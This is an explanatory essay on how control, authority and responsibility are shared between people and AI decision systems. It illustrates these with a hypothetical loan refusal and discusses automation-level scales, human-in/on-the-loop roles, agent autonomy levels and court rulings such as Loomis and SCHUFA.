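# Who controls whom: arrangements of control between humans and AI in decision-making

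## What does it mean to be in control of a decision?

When an organisation uses an AI system to help make decisions, people and software share control over the outcome in ways that vary widely. An AI system here means software that turns data into outputs such as predictions, scores or recommendations. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, employers to sort job applications and lenders to judge who will repay. A person may consult the output and then decide for herself, or the output may take effect before anyone has looked at it. In some delivery firms, software assigns work to people. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have written about who controls whom in these arrangements, but they often mean different things by "control".

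In an invented case, a woman applies to a bank for an $8,000 loan to replace her work van. The bank's scoring system, which its developers built from records of past loans, estimates a 22 per cent chance that she will fail to repay. The bank prefers to lend when that chance is below 15 per cent. Her file also shows almost no income for four months last spring. A loan officer who rang her would learn that she was recovering from an operation then and has worked full time since.

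Suppose the score informs the officer. She sees 22 per cent next to the bank statements, makes the phone call and approves the loan. Now suppose the bank forbids officers to approve anyone above 15 per cent. The score then binds her, because even if she makes the same phone call and believes what she hears, she must refuse the loan. The bank could also replace her with a system that turns down every application above 15 per cent. The scoring software is identical in all three cases. The arrangement matters morally because it determines who could have prevented a harm, in this case the refusal of someone who would have repaid. It also determines whom the affected person can challenge, since arguing with the officer is useful only if she can change the answer.

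### Influence, control and the loop

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on automated vehicles, where Frank Flemisch and colleagues defined control, ability, authority and responsibility together in 2012. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues restated the scheme in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (2024). They hold that an agent controls a situation when it has enough influence to bring the situation to, or keep it in, a state that the agent prefers. A machine's preferred state may simply be the target its designers gave it. An officer who adds a sympathetic note to a loan file influences the committee's decision, but she controls it only if what she does reliably determines the result.

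Controlling a decision requires a loop of perception, choice and action. The loan officer reads the file, chooses an answer and enters it, then sees what happens and adjusts. If she has to follow the score, she still reads the file and enters the answer, but she no longer chooses it. An officer who never learns which of her borrowers repaid can't perceive the long-run results of her decisions, so she can act on each file but can't correct a bad habit. Even diligent lenders have this problem with the applicants they refuse, because nobody finds out whether those applicants would have repaid.

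*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more widely, as the ability to set goals that are achievable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. On that definition, control includes setting the goals, which the officer seldom does. The bank decides what default rate it will tolerate, and she works within it. Nor does a person exercise control by confirming what would have happened anyway, as when an officer approves a hundred applicants whom every rule would have approved. The paper also borrows a requirement from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation, that a controller have enough different responses for the situations it meets. An officer who can only choose "approve" or "decline" has no response that fits a file with a missing page.

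### Ability, authority and responsibility

Ability means having the skill, information, time and means to exercise control. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), who apply the scheme to AI in *Meaningful human control*, explicitly include time. They give the example of an automated car that alerts its driver to a danger only at the last second, which leaves the driver with hardly any ability even though they can still steer. Authority means having permission to exercise control, which someone, usually the employer or the system's designer, grants in advance. Responsibility means having accepted a duty beforehand to see that something goes right, and being open to blame if it doesn't. People and machines can both have ability and authority, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues reserve responsibility for people, so whatever the scoring system does must be traceable to an engineer,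 manager or officer.

Flemisch's group linked the terms with a consistency rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. None of the three can be measured directly, so the rule is easier to apply by comparing sets of decisions. An officer should answer only for decisions she is allowed to make, and she should be allowed to make only those she can make well. Giving her authority beyond her ability is unwise because she would decide matters she can't judge, and holding her responsible beyond her authority is unfair because she would be blamed for decisions that weren't hers to make.

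Suppose the loan officer now has only 30 seconds per file. She sees the score and may overrule it whenever she likes, and the bank blames her for every bad loan and every wrongful refusal. But a file runs to a dozen pages, and the phone call that would have rescued the woman with the van takes ten minutes, in which the officer is due to clear twenty files. If she makes the call, nineteen other applicants' files go unread. So she can judge only the files whose answer is obvious at a glance, though she has authority over all of them and takes the blame for them. An inspector who checked only whether she had the power to overrule the score would miss this gap between her authority and her ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe the same failure in hiring, where a manager with the final say merely signs off what the system recommends.

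The bank could give her ten minutes, or a screen that flags the gap in income and prompts her to ask about it. It could also keep the 30 seconds and stop blaming her for anything she couldn't discover in that time. That would remove the unfairness, but she would still be deciding cases she can't judge, and whoever chose the pace would have to take the blame. Telling her to be more careful changes neither her ability nor her authority. When the 15 per cent rule binds her, the problem is her lack of authority. She may have all afternoon for the file and know exactly what is wrong with the score, but she isn't allowed to act on it.

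Even with ample time and full authority, a person may make little difference to the outcome. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) separates role responsibility, the duties for which a person answers to others, from causal responsibility, her actual contribution to what happens. When she and the automation have similar preferences, her causal share in the model depends mainly on how her abilities compare with the automation's. A sensible loan officer who predicts default much less accurately than the software will mostly follow it, so her presence will hardly change the bank's results. The law may still hold her fully responsible, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) points out. But someone whose average contribution is small can still have real control over a particular file. An officer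 who follows the score in 98 cases out of 100 and rightly overrides it in the other two could have overridden it in any of them.

A drunk driver has neither the perception nor the reflexes to avoid a crash, yet hardly anyone would excuse him, because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Flemisch and colleagues discuss this case from the philosophy of responsibility, and it means the consistency rule can't apply only to the moment of harm. When the bank sent the wrongful refusal, the branch manager who had set the 30-second pace likewise knew nothing of the file and wasn't at the keyboard. But the manager had the ability and authority when choosing that pace a month earlier, and the responsibility attaches to that choice.

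*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which concerns people who direct swarms of robots in emergencies, argues that tying responsibility to control asks too much of real operators, because it presupposes that they can always step in deliberately and with a full grasp of the situation. The paper proposes asking instead whether the surrounding organisation keeps people capable of responding, for instance through displays that highlight evidence against the machine's output and logs of the reasons available at the time. The objection is fair against anyone who expects operators to know everything. It is weaker against the consistency rule, which requires only that blame shrink as ability shrinks. The officer with 30 seconds would probably fail the paper's looser test too.

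### Who may change the arrangement

Change authority is permission to alter who has control, and the 2012 scheme separates it from authority over the task itself. The officer has some if she may pull a file out of automatic processing and decide it herself. The software has some if its settings let it pass an unusual file to her instead of deciding it, which computer scientists call deferral. Change authority may also be limited to proposing a change, which the other side must accept before it takes effect. In a bank, most change authority will usually belong to someone more senior who decides no loans, such as a risk director who can order, at a few days' notice, that every score above 15 per cent trigger a refusal. This power gives the director more control over lending than anyone who decides individual loans.

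The people involved also need to know who or what has control at a given moment. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention a driver who believes the automated car has control while the car's software treats the driver as having it. The same problem can arise at a bank if its officers assume the system has verified incomes and its developers assumed the officers would.

### Control of what?

Control of a machine's behaviour, control of an individual decision and control of a person are different things, though discussions of AI easily confuse them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering, separates direct control of an AI from control of a larger system that contains one. The bank's engineers control the machine's behaviour if they can test the scoring system, correct it and switch it off, but that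 doesn't give the officer control over the van loan. She may understand nothing of the model and be unable to change it, yet still control the decision because she is free to disregard the score.

Chin and colleagues observe that talk of losing control usually concerns the AI itself, but people ultimately care about whether they can still get what they want and need. In the bank's case, the model may do exactly what its developers intended while the bank still turns away sound borrowers and nobody in the branch can correct the mistake.

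Controlling a person works differently again, because people have goals of their own. Chin and colleagues use the example of a delivery company, which controls its drivers indirectly by setting their routes and may promise a bonus for reaching a target. The bank controls its officer this way by setting the 30-second pace. It could go further and have software set the pace, count her overrides and rank her against her colleagues. The software would then control much of her working day, even though she still controlled decisions about applicants.

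### Deciding, answering and paying

A decision-support system supplies information, a score or a recommendation, and leaves a person to decide. The output of a decision-making system takes effect automatically, though in some systems a person can intervene to stop it. If nobody at a bank acts, a loan application waits under decision support but gets an answer under decision-making. Engineers' scales of automation make finer distinctions. One lender can run both kinds of system. Earnest, an American student loan company, had since 2014 put applicants through a three-stage algorithmic process with "knockout rules", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). A knockout rule generally means one that rejects an applicant on a single criterion, regardless of the rest of the file. The National Law Review reported that the company also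 had manual underwriting, meaning assessment by staff, and a process for overriding its models.

Responsibility is a duty, whereas accountability is a relation to somebody else. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines it as a relation in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An officer who carelessly refuses the woman with the van has failed in a duty even if nobody ever asks the officer about it. A chief executive may have to explain a subordinate's mistake to a regulator. Bovens treats accountability as a form of control that works mainly after the fact, while orders and incentives direct conduct beforehand without anyone having to explain herself. An applicant who writes the bank an angry letter has not yet held it to account by this standard, because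 she still needs a body whose judgement has consequences for the bank.

Legal liability determines which party the law makes pay or put things right, and that party is often an organisation. A court can hold a company liable for a collective outcome without working out what each employee contributed. A company can therefore be liable even where there is a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone should be responsible but nobody meets the conditions. In July 2025 the student loan lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the state of Massachusetts. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), these included a failure to mitigate the risk that its AI underwriting models would do disproportionate harm to non-white and non-citizen applicants. The investigation covered both automated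 and manual underwriting, and according to the National Law Review, the regulators found fault with the oversight of both the models and the override process. The state's claim was against the company, whether software or staff had turned an applicant down.

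## What arrangements are possible, and how have they been classified?

Engineers have classified how people and machines share work since at least the 1970s. Their early scales measure how much a machine may do before it has to consult someone. Later schemes look at which part of a job the machine does, whether the outcome depends on a person at all, or what role the system leaves its user. Almost none of them include machines that direct people, so that case has its own vocabulary.

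### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale comes from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms that an operator controls from a distance. Murky water and delayed signals made it hard to guide every movement of an arm by hand, so it was attractive to hand part of the work to a computer. Sheridan and Verplank distinguished ten ways of doing so. In the version that later writers usually follow, which dates from 2000, the computer

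1. offers no help, so that the person makes every decision and takes every action;
2. offers a complete set of options;
3. narrows the options to a few;
4. suggests one option;
5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves;
6. gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts;
7. acts, and always informs the person afterwards;
8. acts, and informs the person only if she asks;
9. acts, and informs the person only if it decides to;
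10. decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

At the bank, a level 4 system would show the officer the word "decline" next to the applicant's name. A level 5 system would draft the refusal letter and send it when she pressed a button. At level 6 the system would send the letter at five o'clock unless she stopped it, and at level 7 it would send the letter on its own and she would find a copy in her inbox the next morning.

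Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, points out that the machine's authority rises from level to level. The scale shows little about what the machine has authority over. Miller, who worked on delegating tasks to drones, adds that a subordinate's freedom also depends on the breadth of the task and the resources available. An assistant whose boss wants only to be in Los Angeles on Monday has a broader task than one whose boss also specifies the website and a non-stop flight. An assistant who may spend $5,000 has more resources than one who has to ask before spending $100. Either of them might still need approval for the final itinerary. By the same reasoning, a program that reformats applicants' phone numbers without telling anyone could be at level 10 and still have very little control over the bank.

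Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the scheme in 2000 by applying levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A single level could not describe, for example, a lender that collects credit records and calculates scores automatically, leaves the decision to an officer, and pays out the money automatically once she has approved.

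The separate levels also draw attention to what happens before anyone decides. Suppose two banks each let an officer make the final decision after seeing the software's suggestion. One bank gives her the applicant's bank statements, while the other gives her a computer-written summary with an average monthly income. An officer who sees only the average wouldn't notice the four months without earnings, so she wouldn't know to ring the woman with the van. She has the same authority at both banks, but the summary leaves her much less able to use it.

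Car makers and regulators have their own scale, SAE J3016, from the engineering body SAE International. It runs from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where the car can drive anywhere without a driver. Up to level 2, the driver must supervise at all times. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions but may signal the driver to take over. At level 4, it needs no driver within those conditions.

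### Gates and switches

Instead of using numbers, many people speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) defines these terms for engineering. With a person in the loop, the system takes no action without her approval. With a person on the loop, it acts independently while she receives updates and gives guidance. With a person out of the loop, it acts alone after any initial instructions from her. According to the paper, the in-the-loop arrangement is better suited to work with long gaps between decisions, such as planning a trajectory.

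Other writers use the same terms differently. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that many systems labelled "human-in-the-loop" are really "AI-in-the-loop", because a person is in control and the AI supports them. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reserves "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and people intervene selectively. A bank that advertises a human in the loop might therefore have an officer who decides every application, or one who sees only one application in fifty.

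Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, try to clear this up by looking at the person's causal role. On their definition, a person is in the loop if the process can't produce an effective decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions when nobody outside it steps in, but she can intervene to prevent, change or override a decision, or the process itself. They compare the person in the loop to a gate, which has to open before anything gets through, and the person on the loop to a switch, which can redirect a process that would run without it.

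Baum and Laux argue that the move from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale changes the kind of role the person has, even though it looks like any other step up. They reason that level 5 requires her approval, while level 6 only gives her time for a veto. Suppose the bank receives 400 applications a day and its one officer needs ten minutes to examine each file properly, so she can examine 48 in an eight-hour day. If nothing takes effect without her approval, the bank decides those 48 applications and the other 352 wait. If the software's decisions go out at five o'clock unless she vetoes them, she does the same work, but the bank decides all 400, and 352 applicants get the machine's answer without anyone having looked at their files.

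The bank might clear the backlog by telling her to approve all 400 files, at 72 seconds each. She would still be a gate, since Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate however routine it becomes. A person can therefore be necessary for a decision and still have very little control over it. A well-prepared person with a veto may protect applicants better than a hurried one who routinely signs off. Baum and Laux read Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation as requiring a gate and Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring a working switch.

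A supervisor who watches the system and rightly leaves a decision alone makes no causal difference to that decision. Baum and Laux don't regard her as idle, because she would have stopped a faulty decision. When she does intervene, she becomes a necessary cause of the result, and in that one case she looks the same as a gatekeeper. She differs from a gatekeeper because all the other decisions took effect without her intervention.

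Whether someone is a gate or a switch also depends on the process. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless she overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than she could react. She is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route. At the bank, it depends on which answers need a signature. A lender worried about bad debts might require an officer to sign every loan it grants but send refusals automatically. It could then truthfully say that a person approves every loan, even though a machine would refuse the woman with the van.

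### When the correction comes, and whose judgement it is

The timing of a correction determines whom it can help. Baum and Laux call it synchronous when a person can step in before a particular decision takes effect. She needn't watch every decision as the system makes it. If the bank holds the day's refusals until five o'clock, a check at four is still in time. (If the letters couldn't leave until she released them, she would be a gate again.)

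Asynchronous correction happens after a decision and changes how the system behaves in future. If a weekly audit showed that the software kept refusing people who had recently been ill, the bank could adjust it. Next month's applicants would benefit, but the woman with the van would still have no loan unless somebody reopened her file.

In anticipatory correction, a person sets limits in advance on what the system may do. The driver who can't intervene in emergency braking may be able to adjust how sensitive the brakes are, and the bank's risk director similarly sets the 15 per cent threshold. Baum and Laux count this as correction only if the person can look at the results and revise the limits. They class a choice that nobody can revisit as ordinary design. They expect anticipatory correction to remain workable where AI systems act too fast, or in too many cases, for anyone to check each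 decision. But it doesn't help an applicant whom the limits treat wrongly, because no one will look at her case before she gets the answer.

A person with a veto also has to notice when the machine is wrong, and that depends partly on where her judgement comes from. Baum and Laux propose a counterfactual test of whether she could in principle have formed the same judgement by independent means. If so, they call the relationship complementary, as with a judge who weighs a defendant's risk score against the case file and the law. If her judgement couldn't have had the same content without the system, they call it hybrid, as with a surgeon who perceives tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display. They also describe a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care and has worked with it for so long that she thinks about danger in its terms, even when she overrides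 it. She is formally a switch, but she is poorly placed to catch the system's errors when she has learned to make the same ones.

Baum and Laux accept that the distinction is a matter of degree and that measuring it will take empirical work. The words "in principle" also make independence rather easy to establish. An officer with 30 seconds per file could in principle have formed her own view from the bank statements, so her relationship with the software counts as complementary, even though in practice she copies the score. To find out whether she judges independently, the bank would have to give her some files without scores and see whether her answers changed.

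### Roles for the user of an AI agent

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program for writing code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies them by the user's role. Its example is one agent, with the same model and tools throughout, whose user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

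A user acting as an operator does the research herself and calls on the agent when she wants something, such as a summary of a report she has open. A collaborator divides the work with the agent, and can rewrite its plan, keep the data analysis for herself and take over any of its tasks. A consultant leaves the planning and the work to the agent, which asks for her preferences and expertise along the way. She can pause it and request changes, but may not be able to take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs something from her, such as a password or her consent to a consequential step. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

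Feng and colleagues' approver has less say than the person at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, whose approval the computer needs for every action it proposes, because she is asked about only some of the agent's actions. She may be able to specify some of these beforehand, such as any action at a login screen, but otherwise the agent has to recognise which of its actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues warn that the agent may do this unreliably, and that a bored user may approve actions without reading them.

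They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple one that does calculations unsupervised in the background all day has a lot. By this argument, a more accurate score doesn't settle whether the bank's officer should approve refusals, veto them or only read about them. Someone at the bank decides that, and could decide differently without changing the model.

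Their proposed measure of autonomy fits this argument badly. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the user helps a little more in each round until it passes, and its autonomy level depends on the least help it needed. But an agent may fail without help because it is bad at the tasks or because its designers made it wait for permission. The success rate by itself can't distinguish these two causes, so the measure would have to rely mostly on logs of what the user did.

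Feng and colleagues also suggest that outside bodies issue "autonomy certificates", which would cap the level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular setting. A developer who gave the agent a new tool would have to renew the certificate. A certificate for the approver level would not guarantee that a human gives the approvals, because the "user" in this scheme may itself be an AI.

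### Who is the head and who is the body?

These scales measure how far the machine acts without people, but they are much worse at measuring its power over people. Sheridan and Verplank's scale, for example, has no level for the officer who must follow the 15 per cent rule. At level 4 the computer suggests an action that the person is free to reject, and from level 5 upwards it carries out the action itself. Someone placing the officer on the scale would probably choose level 4 and describe her as a decision-maker with an adviser. She is a gate by Baum and Laux's definition, because no refusal goes out until she enters it. Baum and Laux add that a causal position is of little use without the information and authority to use it.

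Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, classify systems by automation and technical autonomy. Automation ranges from offering options to acting without informing anyone. Technical autonomy rises as a system becomes harder to trace, less predictable, able to learn and open to outside data. They deliberately leave out degrees of human autonomy, which they take as given and see no value in dividing. Yet one of their opening examples is an Uber driver who receives messages about jobs. An app that offers a driver a job and waits for an answer would sit at their lowest level of automation because the driver decides, even if drivers who declined too often stopped getting offers. Singh and Szajnfarber, who synthesised decades of research into their own taxonomy, found that existing frameworks had concentrated on decision aids and human supervision and had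 neglected newer arrangements.

Miller's scheme comes closest to covering the reversed case. It describes how much authority a supervisor gives a subordinate. With full authority, the subordinate carries out the task without checking in. With less, it must report what it did, accept being overridden, wait for approval, or only recommend or comment. Miller doesn't specify which party is the human, so the scheme also works when the supervisor is software and the subordinate is, for example, a courier who needs its approval to leave the planned route. The scheme would then measure how much freedom the courier has in making the delivery. It would not cover whether the software also sets his pay or can end his contract, though those powers may be why he obeys.

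The names for the reversed case, in which the machine directs the human, come from writing about work and war. A "centaur" is a team in which the human is the head and the machine is the body, such as a chess master working with a chess program. In *Revenge of the Chickenized Reverse-Centaurs* (Pluralistic, 2022), the writer Cory Doctorow calls an Amazon delivery driver a "reverse centaur" because the machine is the head and the driver is the body. Cameras and software monitor the driver's face, eye movements and progress towards a quota.

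Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, prefer the image of the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body, for teams of humans under the control, supervision or command of AI. They expect such teams to be common in future armies because AI has advanced faster at mental work than robots have at moving through mud or handling objects. That makes it easier to replace the person who gives the orders than the people who carry them out. They find the same division of labour in warehouses, where workers fetch items by following instructions on handheld devices.

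*Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (Jadad, 2026) uses "Minotaur" in a broader sense. Its spectrum has five positions: Pure Human, Centaur, Co-equal, Minotaur and Pure AI. A decision's position depends on who frames the problem, who can redirect the work and who answers for the result. In a Centaur, a person does these things with the AI's help, and in a Co-equal arrangement, each side can change the course of the work. In a Minotaur, the AI drives the decision while people handle exceptions, keep a formal override or supply a signature. One example is a hospital where the triage system sets the default order of patients and clinicians have limited power to change it.

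Sparrow and Henschke use "Minotaur" to mean that a machine commands people, whereas Jadad uses it to mean that a machine dominates a decision in which people take part. A loan officer who signs whatever the score implies is part of a Minotaur in Jadad's sense, even if the software has never given her an instruction. Jadad also warns that organisations can drift from a Centaur to a Minotaur as the system improves and people challenge it less, while job titles and sign-off sheets stay the same. A scale of permissions would miss this drift because the permissions don't change. Jadad offers it as something to look out for and has no data on how often it happens.

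The two ends of the spectrum are less useful for describing real organisations, because Jadad defines them by the reason for leaving people or AI out. Pure AI leaves people out because their involvement would make the outcome worse, and Pure Human leaves AI out for the same reason. A bank that removed its loan officers only to save their wages would have no position on the spectrum.

### Are levels worth keeping?

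A machine rarely operates at the same level for all its tasks. In Miller's example of a reconnaissance flight, a subordinate might need approval to launch the aircraft, have full authority over the route to the target, and only recommend how to photograph it. The bank's software might check identities by itself, propose interest rates for the officer's approval, and give only a score for the lending decision. These levels may also change during the day. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes autonomy as a continuum along which a system can move as conditions change.

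Critics have drawn strong conclusions from difficulties like these. A Defense Science Board briefing on *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the US Department of Defense "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" and develop a reference framework instead. According to Canellas and Haga (2020), Sheridan has explained that he never intended his levels as "a prescription for designing automation". He has also criticised US regulators' categories for automated vehicles as unsuited to their context. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning went further, writing in a journal debate that the whole approach "has lost its momentum and is approaching a crisis" (described in EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*).

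Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the scheme he helped to write. He replies to the engineer David Kaber that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others can address some of the doubts about its use in design. In the model, more automation tends to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but it can leave people less able to cope when the automation fails. A designer needs some way to describe the degree of automation in order to weigh these effects.

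Classifying automation by level is also useful in law. Simmler and Frischknecht argue that the degree of automation affects who had control and therefore who is responsible, and that higher levels call for greater precautions. If the woman with the van sued, a court would want to know whether the software had waited for the officer's approval.

The critics are right that a single level assigned to a whole product will be wrong for some of what the product does. Their objection is much weaker when each task has its own level. If the bank's software is specified as level 6 for refusals and level 5 for interest rates, a designer can build it and an inspector can check it. The inspector still couldn't tell from these levels whether the officer has enough time, or whether the same software ranks her against her colleagues.

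### Seven arrangements for one loan

Sheridan and Verplank's scale includes AI that serves as an instrument, advises, proposes, acts subject to a veto or acts alone, in roughly increasing order of independence. Trading control means moving between these levels during the work. The scale does not include AI that directs people. The table applies each arrangement to the woman with the van, at a bank where a risk director sets the lending rules. In most rows, the person who can change the arrangement never sees her file.

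| Arrangement | What happens to her application | Who must act before she gets an answer | Who can stop a wrongful refusal | Who can change the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as instrument | The officer has software add up the income on the bank statements, then judges the file herself | The officer | The officer | The officer, who can do the sums another way; the risk director |
| AI advises | The officer sees the 22 per cent estimate and decides | The officer | The officer | The risk director, who could make the score binding |
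| AI proposes and a person approves | The software drafts a refusal and sends it once the officer approves | The officer | The officer, by withholding approval | The risk director |
| AI acts and a person may veto | The refusal goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it | Nobody | The officer, until five o'clock | The risk director |
| AI acts alone within preset limits | The software immediately refuses anyone above 15 per cent | Nobody | Nobody, before it takes effect | The risk director, who can move the limit for later applicants |
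| Control is traded between the two | The software decides ordinary files but hands this one to the officer because of the gap in income | The officer, after the handover | The officer, if the software hands the file over or she takes it | The software and the officer, file by file, under rules that the risk director sets |
| AI directs people | The software gives the officer the file, allows her 30 seconds and instructs her to enter a refusal | The officer, on the software's instruction | The officer, but only by disobeying | The risk director and the managers who run the software |

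## When does a machine's advice become the decision?

A bank can call its score "advice" and still refuse nearly everyone who scores above 15 per cent. Its officers may be allowed to override the score, but if they rarely do, applicants will fare much as they would if the score were binding. The label "decision support" describes what the designers intended, but whether the score determines the outcome depends on how people use it. Courts in Wisconsin, Luxembourg and Minnesota have had to consider this question in cases about a prison sentence, a loan and the cost of nursing-home care, respectively.

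### A risk score at sentencing

Wisconsin prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The report carried a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. When the judge ruled out probation, he cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the COMPAS assessment. He imposed consecutive sentences of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement.

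Loomis argued that the COMPAS score had denied him due process because its workings were a trade secret, it described groups rather than individuals, and it took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use the score. They may consider it when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, when judging whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and when setting the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

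The court required every background report with a COMPAS score to include these limits and five cautions:

- The developer has kept secret how the tool weighs its factors.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population.
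- The developer designed it for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

A judge who reads all five warnings will know to be careful, but not how far to discount a score of eight out of ten. The permitted and prohibited uses of the score are also hard to separate in practice. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether an offender can be supervised in the community, but if the answer is no, the offender will usually go to prison, and the score is not supposed to determine that.

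Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, because relying on something means depending on it. The distinction is sensible but hard for an outsider to apply. The best evidence that Loomis's judge had only considered the score was his statement, at a later hearing, that he would have passed the same sentence without it. He may have been right, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he wouldn't have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But anyone who has seen a score will find it difficult to know what they would have thought without it.

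The judge also explained that the score had reinforced what he concluded from Loomis's history. But COMPAS scores are based largely on criminal history, and Loomis's report listed twelve arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. The score therefore partly reflected facts the judge already had, which made it weaker confirmation than it looked. Justice Abrahamson, in another separate opinion, wanted judges to set out the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She admitted that her own court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had got few answers. The court had also refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from the company that made it.

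### A credit score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders scores for how likely people are to pay their debts. A woman known in the case as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her, and she asked the agency what data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

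In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) examined, in turn, the three conditions in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The judges first considered whether a score can be a "decision". The regulation doesn't define the word, but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example and states that a decision "may include a measure". The court concluded that the term was broad enough to cover calculating someone's creditworthiness. The second condition was met because SCHUFA indisputably produced its scores by automated profiling. For the third condition, that the decision significantly affect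 the person, the judges relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly, and producing it was already an automated decision, even though a different company would send the refusal.

The judges supported this reading by considering what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the logic of its score, because it wouldn't have decided anything. The bank might have to explain the score but generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. An applicant could ask both and never learn why she had been refused.

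This reasoning depends on how lenders behave. As a Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) points out, the court took as given the German judges' description of how lenders rely on scores. The court didn't say what share of refusals would be enough for a lender to draw "strongly" on a score. If banks routinely lent to people with poor scores, the agency's same calculation might not count as a decision.

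The bank in the van case produces its own score rather than getting one from a separate agency, so the argument would be about whether the officer played a large enough part in the refusal to keep it from being "solely" automated. Baum and Laux note that their distinction doesn't settle what the law counts as a decision. An officer whose signature is necessary is a gate in their sense, yet in the SCHUFA case the automated decision came before any bank employee could sign.

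### A person who could have decided otherwise

The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. A company may make a solely automated decision about a person only if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, EU or national law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

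Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a lender cannot avoid all this simply by having someone sign each refusal. Human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The officer bound by the 15 per cent rule and the officer with 30 seconds per file would both fail this test.

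The CJEU ruled on the right to an explanation in February 2025, in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complicated formula would not meet that standard, but it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. For the woman with the van, that might mean learning that her estimate would have been below 15 per cent if she had earned her usual income last spring. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

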